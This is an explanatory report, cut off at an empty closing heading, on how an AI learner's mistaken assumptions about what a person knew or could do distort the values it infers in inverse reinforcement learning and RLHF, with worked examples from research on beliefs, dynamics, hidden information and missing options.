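# How mistakes about what a person knew or could do distort the values an AI infers

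## How does a machine infer what a person values from what the person does?

Someone walks past a good café because they wrongly think it is closed, and has coffee at a worse one further on. If a machine records the walk and assumes the person knew the opening hours, it will conclude that they prefer the worse café. The record is accurate, but the machine's mistake about what the person knew led to a false estimate of what they like.

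Many AI systems infer what people want from evidence, because nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about in a form a machine can use. The evidence includes what people do, which of two outputs they prefer, and how they correct a robot or rate an answer. Values shape all of this evidence, but so do the person's beliefs, the options open to them and their skill at choosing. To infer the values, a machine has to make assumptions about these other influences, and an error in those assumptions becomes an error in the inferred values. In this report, the learner is the machine that infers values, the demonstrator is the person whose actions it observes, and an evaluator is a person who compares, rates or corrects an AI's behaviour.

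### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the situation at one moment, for example that the walker is at the corner, it is ten past four, and café A is open. An action is something the person can do in that state, such as turning left. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes after an action, often partly by chance. A reward function gives each step or outcome a number for how much the person values it. The return is the total reward over a course of events, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. A policy is a rule for which action someone takes in each state, or how likely they are to take it.

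Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a difficulty IRL still faces. For instance, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good. This ambiguity leaves the learner with several candidates it cannot tell apart. The café example shows a different problem, in which a mistake about the person can make the learner reject the right candidate.

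In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge behaviour, so they don't have to perform it themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip was better. They trained one neural network to fit a reward function to the answers, and another to learn a policy that scored well on that reward function. People then compared clips of the policy's newest attempts, and their answers were used to update the reward function. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the simulated robot a backflip, even though it is far from obvious how to write a reward function for a backflip by hand.

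Developers of language models adopted the recipe. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; latest version September 2026) describes it in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also train models to imitate good answers, and they apply reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the result. Lambert still considers RLHF and closely related methods central for preferences that no program can check, such as those about tone and style.

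### The Boltzmann formula

Both methods need a rule that connects what a person values to what the person chooses. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better options exponentially more often, with random errors:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person picked, and C is the choice set, all the options they picked from. The sum Σ runs over every option c′ in C. The reward function is r, and r(c) is the reward of whatever option c leads to. The function exp is the exponential, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The left-hand side is the probability that someone with reward function r picks c out of C.

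If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option. With only two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in reward. For behaviour over many steps, the common version replaces r(c) with the expected return from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards.

The learner uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the observed choice to the reward function. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies that by the probability the formula gives to the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many kinds of evidence can be treated this way, as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the choice set is the two clips shown. In a demonstration, it is every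 course of action the demonstrator could have shown. When someone switches a robot off, the options are to press the button or leave it alone, and the press is evidence that the person would rather the robot stop where it is than carry on.

When applied to comparisons, the formula is also known as the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues used it to fit their reward function. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other. Nearly a decade later, the formula remains the default. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to both demonstrations and comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) also takes it as the standard account of human choice, but proposes varying β between comparisons according to how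 reliable the feedback is likely to be.

### What a behavioural model fixes besides values

A behavioural model is the learner's assumption about how a person's values produce their behaviour. One example is the Boltzmann formula, and a stricter one is the assumption that people always choose the best option. Every method needs a behavioural model, because without one, no choice can count as evidence for or against any reward function. Xing (2026) makes this point about reward learning in general in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, because the Boltzmann formula still links choices to rewards.

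The formula has an open place for values, r, and another for noise, β. Four further things about the person come in less visibly.

To infer what a person values, a learner has to account for what the person believes about the facts. If it evaluates a choice to go to a café by what the person would really have found there, it is using its own knowledge in place of theirs. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person knew about the closure has to explain the trip some other way, such as by inferring that they like walks. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. This person may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what they value.

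Textbook IRL also assumes that both the demonstrator and the learner know the dynamics. Suppose a driver overestimates how quickly a car stops on a wet road and so brakes late. A learner that assumes the driver understands the physics will mistake the late braking for a taste for risk.

The learner also has to assume the choice set C, unless it presents the options to the person itself. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unobserved choice set is easy to get wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. If the learner assumes the shopper saw both, the shopper will seem to like paying more.

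Planning ability is easy to overlook because the Boltzmann formula already allows for some human error, but only for random error around a correct estimate of what each action is worth. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would have to estimate those values perfectly to behave in exactly this way. People's real errors tend to lean in one direction. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random error was very confident that she did not care about the paper. A second learner, which also allowed for people overweighting the immediate present, never became confident of that.

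*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) found the same pattern with food. A simulated agent ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a vegetarian café on one. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The paper's model, which accounted for temptation, assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café.

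Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) that evaluators may judge a clip not just by what happened in it but also by what they believe the AI can do next. Standard RLHF is based on the assumption that they judge only what happened.

Any difference between the behavioural model and the way the person really behaves is misspecification, and some of it is always present. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a full account of how human preferences lead to human behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead assume some version of "optimal, plus noise". The practical question is which differences do harm, and Skalse and Abate prove that some small ones can lead to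 very large errors in the inferred reward.

### Two cafés, worked through

A learner might have two hypotheses about the walker. Under hypothesis 1, café A is worth 2 to the walker and café B is worth 0. Under hypothesis 2, the values are reversed. The learner starts with equal priors and sets β to 1. The walker goes to B.

If the walker knew that both cafés were open, the formula gives this visit a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) on hypothesis 2, which is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. On hypothesis 1 the probability is 1 / 8.39, or 12%. The priors were equal, so the learner now assigns a probability of 88% to "prefers B". Each further visit to B multiplies the odds by 7.39, so after five visits in all the odds are about 22,000 to 1.

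Now suppose that the walker was going to have coffee somewhere and was sure that A was closed. B was then the only café they could have chosen, so the visit has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis. The right answer stays at 50%, however many times they make the same visit.

The table adds three learners designed to be more careful. Two still assume full knowledge but allow for more noise. One of these halves β, and the other uses Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance for random answers. The third starts with a 50% probability that the walker has believed all along that A is closed.

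| What the learner assumes | "Prefers B" after one visit | "Prefers B" after five visits |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, β = 1 | 88% | 99.995% (22,000 to 1) |
| Full knowledge, β = 0.5 | 73% | 99.3% (148 to 1) |
| Full knowledge, β = 1, 10% of choices random | 84% | 99.98% (4,400 to 1) |
| An even chance that the walker thinks A is closed | 63% | 60% |
| The walker is sure that A is closed | 50% | 50% |

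Extra noise slows the learner's move towards the wrong conclusion but doesn't stop it. Noise averages out over many observations, but the walker's belief about A is the same on every trip, so each visit pushes the inference in the same direction. More data therefore makes the wrong model more confident. The learner that allows for a false belief never goes above 64%, and it drifts back towards 50% as the unbroken run of visits to B grows, because we would expect someone who thinks A is shut to go to B every time.

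A learner that correctly models a person's mistake can learn from choices that would otherwise reveal nothing about what the person values. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a man who has watched a coin land heads six times in a row. He arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails he arranges the opposite. A learner that assumes he knows the true odds can't infer which berry he prefers, because he is equally likely to get blueberries either way. But if he believes that a run is due to end, the learner can infer that he prefers blueberries, because he always assigns them to the outcome he thinks is more likely.

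As in the café example, an evaluator in RLHF can overlook something. Two answers may get equal numbers of votes because they are equally good, or because the difference between them is large but hard to see. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model infers a small difference in reward in both cases. In Xing's analysis, the number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better is inversely proportional to the square of the evaluator's attention, so halving the attention quadruples the number needed.

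When evaluators pay more attention to some pairs than others, even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the correct ranking. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and a majority of evaluators gets every pair right. If B's advantage over C is obvious but A's advantage over C is subtle, evaluators choose B over C by a far bigger margin than they choose A over C, and the fitted reward can rank B above A. Xing derives this result from a simplified model of attention. As that model predicts, votes on pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, contain cycles beyond what chance would produce, which no single scale of reward can represent.

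### Copying a person and helping a person

For some purposes, such mistakes don't matter much. The learner that wrongly assigns 99.995% probability to "prefers B" correctly predicts that the walker will go to B tomorrow, as long as the walker still thinks A is closed. A machine built to imitate the walker would also do well. Skalse and Abate note that when IRL is used to clone behaviour, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, provided they help with the cloning.

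The advantage of a reward function over a copied policy, however, is that it should carry over to new circumstances, which is where the error appears. If a sign saying "open" goes up outside café A, the prediction fails. Steinhardt and Evans give a stronger example, in which a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, while a model that includes the goal but gets some detail of the plan wrong may well score lower. Choosing between the models by accuracy can therefore favor the worse one. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task.

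Helping someone is more demanding still. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines the problem as a game in which the person and the robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. A robot that has learned the wrong function will work towards the wrong thing. In the café example, an assistant that books a table for the walker will book it at B, even if it knows that A is open.

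An inferred value may be wrong even if it predicts what a person does in new situations. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or is sure he would relapse. "Bob values smoking" predicts his behavior across a wide range of circumstances, including many that have never arisen. Most people would still not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes, but they base that judgment on what they know about addiction, which a record of Bob's behavior doesn't include.

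## What happens when the person believed something different from the learner?

The walker in the café example was wrong about a fact, whether café A was open. Someone can also have the facts right but be wrong about the dynamics, like the driver who overestimates how quickly a car stops on a wet road. Sometimes the person knows something the learner doesn't, and Steinhardt and Evans point out that the best available plan can then look irrational to the learner. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, and their methods differ in what they can recover and what assumptions they require.

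### Wrong about the facts

One remedy for the café problem is to have the learner infer the walker's beliefs along with their tastes. Evans and colleagues built a learner that does this. They describe a simulated person, or agent, by five things:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

The prior belief p(s) gives a probability to each possible state of the world, for example 90% that a noodle shop is open. The utility function U serves as the reward function, and the noise parameter α is the same as β in the Boltzmann formula. The parameter k sets how steeply the agent discounts later rewards. The type Y specifies whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it foresees how discounting will affect its later choices.

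An agent with a given θ starts from its prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever it sees something new. If it finds the noodle shop's door locked, it stops believing that the shop is open. It calculates each action's expected utility by averaging over the states it considers possible, then chooses an action using the Boltzmann formula. Textbook IRL would use the true state instead of the agent's beliefs.

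The learner runs the process in reverse:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

The learner uses Bayes' rule again, applying it to a grid of possible values for all five components, with a uniform prior over a bounded range for each. This gives a probability for every combination of tastes, beliefs and weaknesses.

The test town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. In one episode the agent reaches the café by a detour past the noodle shop, which is closed. The learner isn't told whether the agent knew this. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, the detour is most probable when it likes noodles a great deal. If the agent thought the shop was closed, its liking for noodles wouldn't affect the route, so the route is no evidence about that liking. The learner weighs these two possibilities against two others, that the agent may have walked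 at random or may have been avoiding the doughnuts.

### Giving in to temptation

The doughnut explanation uses hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology and economics in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

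In the model, each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and regretted afterwards. In an invented example, the discount rate k is 1, the doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −5 a step later, and the café meal is worth 2 and then 6. The totals are 3 and 8, so the café is better overall. When the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café six, the discounted values are 0.77 and 1.04, so the agent sets off for the café. Three steps later, the doughnut shop is one step away and the café three. The discounted values are now 2.33 and 1.70, so the agent goes in for a doughnut.

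A naive agent doesn't predict this, because it assumes its later self will weigh things as it does now. A sophisticated agent predicts its own lapse and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If there is no such route, it goes straight to the nearest doughnut branch, unless it values the café so highly that it correctly predicts it will walk past the shop.

The naive agent's walk is informative because a simple preference for doughnuts or for the café can't explain it. An agent that just wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch, and one that just wanted the café would have kept walking. The learner concludes that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If the agent is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

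The same reasoning explains why the learner still gave a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, even though the agent ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. On the café trip, the agent took the long way round. A learner that models temptation can interpret this as an effort to avoid doughnuts, which suggests that the agent gave in to temptation on the other two trips. A learner that doesn't model temptation has to treat the café trip as noise, and its predictions of future choices become vague. The 0.59 is not a strong conclusion, and it depends partly on the prior. It rises as the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents.

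Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that the agent was well informed and showed them earlier trips that suggested it preferred the café. These people then rated four explanations of each walk. They rated temptation highest for the naive agent and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. Another 71 people, who had no such background, wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and their top three explanations were the same as the model's. One person wrote of the agent that had passed the nearer doughnut branch, "He did not know there was a closer location". In a third group, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The reported margin was seven points either way, so this is compatible with an even split, but one would expect a much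 more lopsided result if people had simply counted visits.

Agreement with human judges shows that the learner reasons as people do, but not that its inferences are correct. The paper lists finding a better standard as a priority. The method also works only if the person's mistake is among those the learner considers. In the restaurant town, the learner had a complete map and allowed for the agent being wrong about which shops were open. It also assumed that agents update their beliefs perfectly and never forget. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. A model of this kind has trouble with a person who forgets some strings of characters but not others, and might infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

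### Wrong about the dynamics

A learner can list the shops that might be closed, but it's harder to list every wrong belief a person might have about how a machine responds to its controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such beliefs from how people act when their goal is already known.

The usual way to learn dynamics is to record which state follows each action. This gives the real dynamics, whereas what the learner needs is the state that the person expected, which no recording contains. But if someone is known to want a soft landing and fires the engine too late, they probably expected to fall more slowly. The method turns this idea into two equations:

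Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value the person assigns to taking action a in state s. V(s) is the value of being in s, and the sum runs over all available actions. R is the reward function, γ is the discount factor, and T is the internal dynamics model, which gives the probability the person assigns to each next state s′. The person picks each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the Boltzmann formula again.

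Standard IRL sets T to the real dynamics and infers R. Here the person first performs training tasks for which R is known, and the program infers T. It adjusts T and Q together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever Q violates the first equation. It then holds T fixed and uses it to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

A single training task is not enough to work out what the person believed. Someone who believed that every action led straight to the goal would have no reason to choose one action over another, so that belief could explain any behaviour. This explanation fails when there are several tasks with different goals, because the same action would have to lead to several different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried a further restriction, which assumes that the person mixes up the controls and expects an action to do what some other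 available action really does.

In a simulated grid world, an artificial user had badly distorted beliefs about the dynamics and acted almost optimally given those beliefs. A standard IRL algorithm that assumed the user understood the real dynamics failed to learn the rewards. The same algorithm learned them accurately when it used the recovered model of the user's beliefs. A variant of an earlier method, which estimated rewards and dynamics at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage approach. The tasks with known goals therefore contributed substantially to the two-stage approach's accuracy.

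In the test with real people, twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which provided nine tasks with known goals. The internal dynamics model had seven adjustable settings, including engine power and game speed, and the version that best explained the play had a slower game speed than the real game. This fits the players' behavior, since they acted as though gravity were weaker than it was and crashed a lot.

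The system then used the model to help the players. Each time a player pressed a key, it worked out where they expected the lander to go and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. With this help, players landed safely significantly more often and crashed less. They took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

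This is indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, since a player's true internal model can't be observed. The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower game is easier whatever the player believes about gravity. Players who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too slowly might well have also played in a way that fitted a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The system also inferred only where the human players wanted the lander to go next. The test of whether the method can recover a whole reward function used simulated users.

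The method assumes that people act almost optimally given what they believe, that their beliefs stay the same while they play, and that the learner knows the real dynamics. It also needs the internal model to be simple. In principle it could work without known goals, but Reddy and colleagues found that not knowing the goals usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

### Inferring the values and the beliefs together

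Often there are no tasks with known goals, because the person's goals are what the learner is trying to find out. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer the reward function and the beliefs about dynamics together from evaluators' ratings of a robot's behaviour.

One paper describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. The robot sensibly skips the living room, which has a hardwood floor, and cleans every other room. The owner doesn't know about the problem and gives it a low rating. If the robot instead gets stuck in the living room and slowly manages to clean it, an owner who thinks it was designed to clean one room at a time may give it a high rating. A learner that assumed the owner understood the robot would misinterpret both ratings.

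In their model, an evaluator forms an expectation of what the robot should do, based on what they want and what they think the robot's actions lead to, then rates the robot by how closely it matches. The rating is the maximum score multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the expected policy assigns to the robot's actions. The learner starts with a prior over how much each feature of the world matters to the evaluator and another over what the evaluator thinks each action does, and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

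The first test used a seven-by-seven grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some simulated evaluators believed the "up" and "down" actions were swapped, and others had all four directions mixed up. The table shows how far each method's estimated rewards were from the true ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Assumption about the person's beliefs | Up and down swapped | All directions mixed up |
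|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's method | Unknown, to be inferred | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Variant of an earlier joint method | Unknown, to be inferred | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method with beliefs held fixed | Correct | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard IRL | Correct | 23.32 | 28.02 |

In both methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct, the reward estimates moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. For example, suppose an evaluator wants the robot to go to the top of the grid but thinks that "down" will take it there. They give high marks when the robot chooses "down", and the learner infers that the evaluator wants the robot at the bottom.

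The second test used real people and a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can carry an umbrella, which keeps it dry but makes it more likely to spill the coffee. Participants saw either a wheeled robot or a humanoid one. Gong and Zhang set the dynamics so that the humanoid was less likely to spill, but participants believed the reverse. On a five-point scale, they rated the added risk of a spill at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

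From ratings of seven demonstrations, the full method correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry than about avoiding spills. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite. A likely reason is that approving of the umbrella is much stronger evidence that someone minds the rain if they expect a spill than if they think the humanoid hardly ever spills.

The study is small. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people for each robot and kept 12 after discarding careless responses. Different people rated the two robots, so the reversal is a difference between group averages, and a single survey question measured what participants really wanted. Still, the study shows that the sign of an inferred preference can flip with real people whose mistaken beliefs came only from the robot's appearance.

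Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of rewards and beliefs can fit the same ratings equally well, and that inferring beliefs as well as rewards makes this ambiguity worse. They use priors to choose among the combinations. They also have to assume that they know how people turn wants and beliefs into ratings. This assumption lets them avoid the limit Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, that behaviour alone can't separate people's values from the way they plan.

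A later method, described by Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also estimates a demonstrator's rewards and beliefs about dynamics together, but its prior includes an explicit setting for how accurate those beliefs are likely to be. They found that the learned policy performed more robustly when the prior treated the demonstrator as highly accurate. However, better performance doesn't make such a strong prior suitable for someone like the coffee-robot participants, because it brings the learner back towards the textbook assumption that the demonstrator understands how the world works.

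Neuroscientists have developed a similar idea, called inverse rational control, to study animals. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. In their example, an agent moves through a virtual world to catch a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears, so it has to track the unseen target using noisy information about its own movement. The method first trains a neural network to act well under a wide range of possible internal models and preferences, then searches for the combination that makes the observed behaviour most probable. With simulated agents, it recovered the true settings about as precisely as the amount of data allowed. The method assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of the task and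 is wrong only about its parameters, such as how noisy its senses are. Without constraints like these, Daptardar and colleagues note, estimating both rewards and dynamics is generally ill-posed.

### When the person knows more than the learner

In all of these cases the learner understood the situation better than the person did. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe the reverse in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Treatment A works best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of all patients, and treatment B works best for those with high blood pressure. Doctors check blood pressure and always prescribe the right treatment, but the learner's dataset leaves blood pressure out.

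The learner sees no difference between the patients, and doctors give B to 75% of them and A to the rest. Using the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, it infers that B is worth about 1.1 more than A, because the odds are three to one and exp(1.1) is about 3. It concludes that B is the better treatment for everyone and that doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time. More records of the same kind will only increase its confidence in this conclusion.

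If the learner acts on this reward function, it prescribes B to every patient and is right for 75% of them, while the doctors were right for all of them. A learner that instead copies the doctors' frequencies prescribes A to a random quarter of patients, so it is right for only 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Giving the first learner a blood pressure monitor afterwards doesn't help, because its reward function doesn't depend on blood pressure.

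Economists have long attributed this kind of apparent randomness to information the analyst lacks. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economic models of repeated choice usually assume the person chooses optimally and the analyst sees only some of what the person sees. If the hidden part adds a random amount to the payoff of each option, and those amounts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the result is the same formula that machine-learning researchers use for people who make random errors. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right. An economist would not conclude that the doctors had made mistakes, but without the missing column would still not know which patients should get treatment A.

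Benac and colleagues say that the choice between the two readings depends on whether one trusts the data and concludes that the doctors err, or trusts the doctors and concludes that the data are incomplete. They take the second view and ask how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to have been right. Their method first fits an ordinary reward function and holds it fixed. For each patient, it then looks for the smallest adjustment to the rewards that would make the recorded treatments look close to optimal. The average size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

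In simulated navigation tasks where the researchers knew the answer, the adjustments were about the right size, at 1.2 and 1.1 when the demonstrator had one hidden yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when there were two. In a cancer treatment simulator, the size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition. They also tested the method on real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. When conventional IRL had all the recorded variables, it matched 63% of clinicians' decisions, and the method needed adjustments averaging 5.63 to explain the rest as well as it could. When only the time of each decision was available, the adjustments averaged 13.66.

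The method raised the match in intensive care to about 90%, but partly because it adjusts the rewards separately for every patient until the decisions fit. The comparison of sizes is more informative, but it still can't distinguish a missing fact from a real mistake, since the method assumes that clinicians are close to optimal. The method also estimates only how much information is missing, not what that information is.

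### What a learner can recover from an expert who sees more

Causal imitation learning is about when a learner that sees less than the demonstrator can still do as well, and which of its observations the learner should use. It does not involve inferring what the demonstrator values.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe drones that film traffic from above. The footage shows each car's speed and position but not the tail lights of the car in front, which drivers use to decide whether to accelerate. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always makes the right choice and scores 1. In the footage, that choice looks like a coin toss, so a learner that reproduces it perfectly chooses at random and scores 0.5.

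Whether copying works depends on how the hidden fact affects the outcome. The tail lights affect both what the driver does and which action is safe. If they affected only the driver's choice, copying would do no harm. For example, doctors might choose between two equally good brands of a drug according to which one is in stock. A learner that doesn't know what is in stock can prescribe the brands in the same proportions, and its patients will do just as well.

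Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact condition, the π-backdoor criterion, using a causal diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The criterion is met if the learner can see a set of facts such that, among cases where those facts are the same, the demonstrator's choice is connected with the outcome only through the choice's own effect. The learner can then match the demonstrator's performance by copying how they act given those facts. If there is no such set, no policy is guaranteed to match that performance in every situation that fits the diagram, although the learner can sometimes use the actual frequencies in the data to match it another way. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the criterion to a series of decisions, such as those of a driver who reacts to car horns that a silent video doesn't capture.

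A learner that meets the condition matches the demonstrator's results without inferring what the demonstrator wanted. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when the reward function is unknown, observational data can't determine a policy's expected reward. The learner has to assume that the demonstrator was doing well. It also needs the causal diagram, which the data alone usually don't supply.

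Under the condition, a learner must sometimes ignore something it can see. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained learners on demonstrations by a simulated ant-like robot navigating a maze. The demonstrator knows which way it is facing. The learner has only a compass to judge direction, and the wind disturbs both the compass and the robot's movement. During training, the compass tends to point east when the demonstrator turns right, because an eastward gust causes both. A learner that picks up this pattern runs into walls once the wind changes. To meet the condition, the learner must leave out the compass and rely on its position, joint angles and speed.

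Earlier causal methods did well only on short tasks. One that cloned the demonstrator's choices reached 89% of the demonstrator's success rate in a medium-sized maze, 71% in a large one, and 31% when a humanoid robot had to take more than a thousand steps. Small errors added up until the robot was in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover. The two new methods of Tagor and colleagues averaged about 90% across all the tasks, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded. To make the calculation manageable, the new methods assume that hidden influences last only a limited number of steps and that the causal structure stays the same over time.

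A demonstrator's past behaviour can also reveal some of what they know. If a doctor has prescribed treatment A to the same patient twice this week, the patient probably has low blood pressure. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) uses this kind of history, but separates what only the expert sees from disturbances that neither the expert nor the learner sees. In its example, airline staff set ticket prices using knowledge of seasons and events that the dataset omits. Operating costs also push prices up or down in ways the staff didn't know about when they set them. A learner should try to infer the influence of seasons and events from past prices, and avoid imitating the changes caused by operating costs.

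It can do both under two assumptions. The unseen disturbance has to be added to the expert's intended action, and it has to fade, so that disturbances more than a known number of steps apart are unrelated. History from more than that many steps ago carries information about the current situation but none about the current disturbance, so the learner can use it to separate the two. This is the method of instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate cause and effect when they can't run an experiment. It gives the learner the best available guess, based on the history, at what the expert would do, but it doesn't recover the facts the expert was acting on. If fuel stays expensive throughout the data, the second assumption fails, and the learner can't tell a high price that the staff chose from one they had to charge because of fuel costs.

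## What happens when the person could do less than the learner supposes?

The airline staff who had to charge more because of fuel costs knew what they wanted and understood their market, but they had less freedom than a learner might suppose. Many people likewise lack an option that others have, lack the skill or time to find the best one, or are still finding out what the options are like. A learner that overestimates what someone could do will mistake such a limit for a preference.

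### Missing options

Suppose a commuter who has no car takes the train 70 times and the bus 30 times. In the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, the gap in reward between two options is the logarithm of the ratio in which the person chooses them. The train's reward is therefore higher than the bus's by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If the learner knows the commuter has no car, this gap is all it can infer. The car is not in the choice set C, so its reward does not appear in the formula, and the learner's belief about how much the commuter would like driving does not change.

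A learner that includes a car among the commuter's options interprets all 100 trips as choices not to drive. If the commuter liked driving as much as taking the bus, the formula would give the car 23% of trips, and the chance of 100 trips without it would be about 4 in a trillion. For that chance to reach 50%, the car's reward has to be about 3.8 lower than the bus's, which is more than four times the gap between bus and train. The fit keeps improving as the car's reward falls further, so only the learner's prior stops it from inferring an unlimited dislike of cars.

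Both learners correctly estimate the gap between train and bus, because in this formula the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is in the set. But the mistaken learner can misjudge other options if it describes them by features such as speed, cost and privacy. To explain why the commuter never drives, it may conclude that they dislike privacy or don't care how long the journey takes, and then fail to suggest a taxi on a day when no trains are running. A recommender system makes the same mistake when it counts films a user never scrolled down to as films the user rejected.

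### Which errors about options do harm

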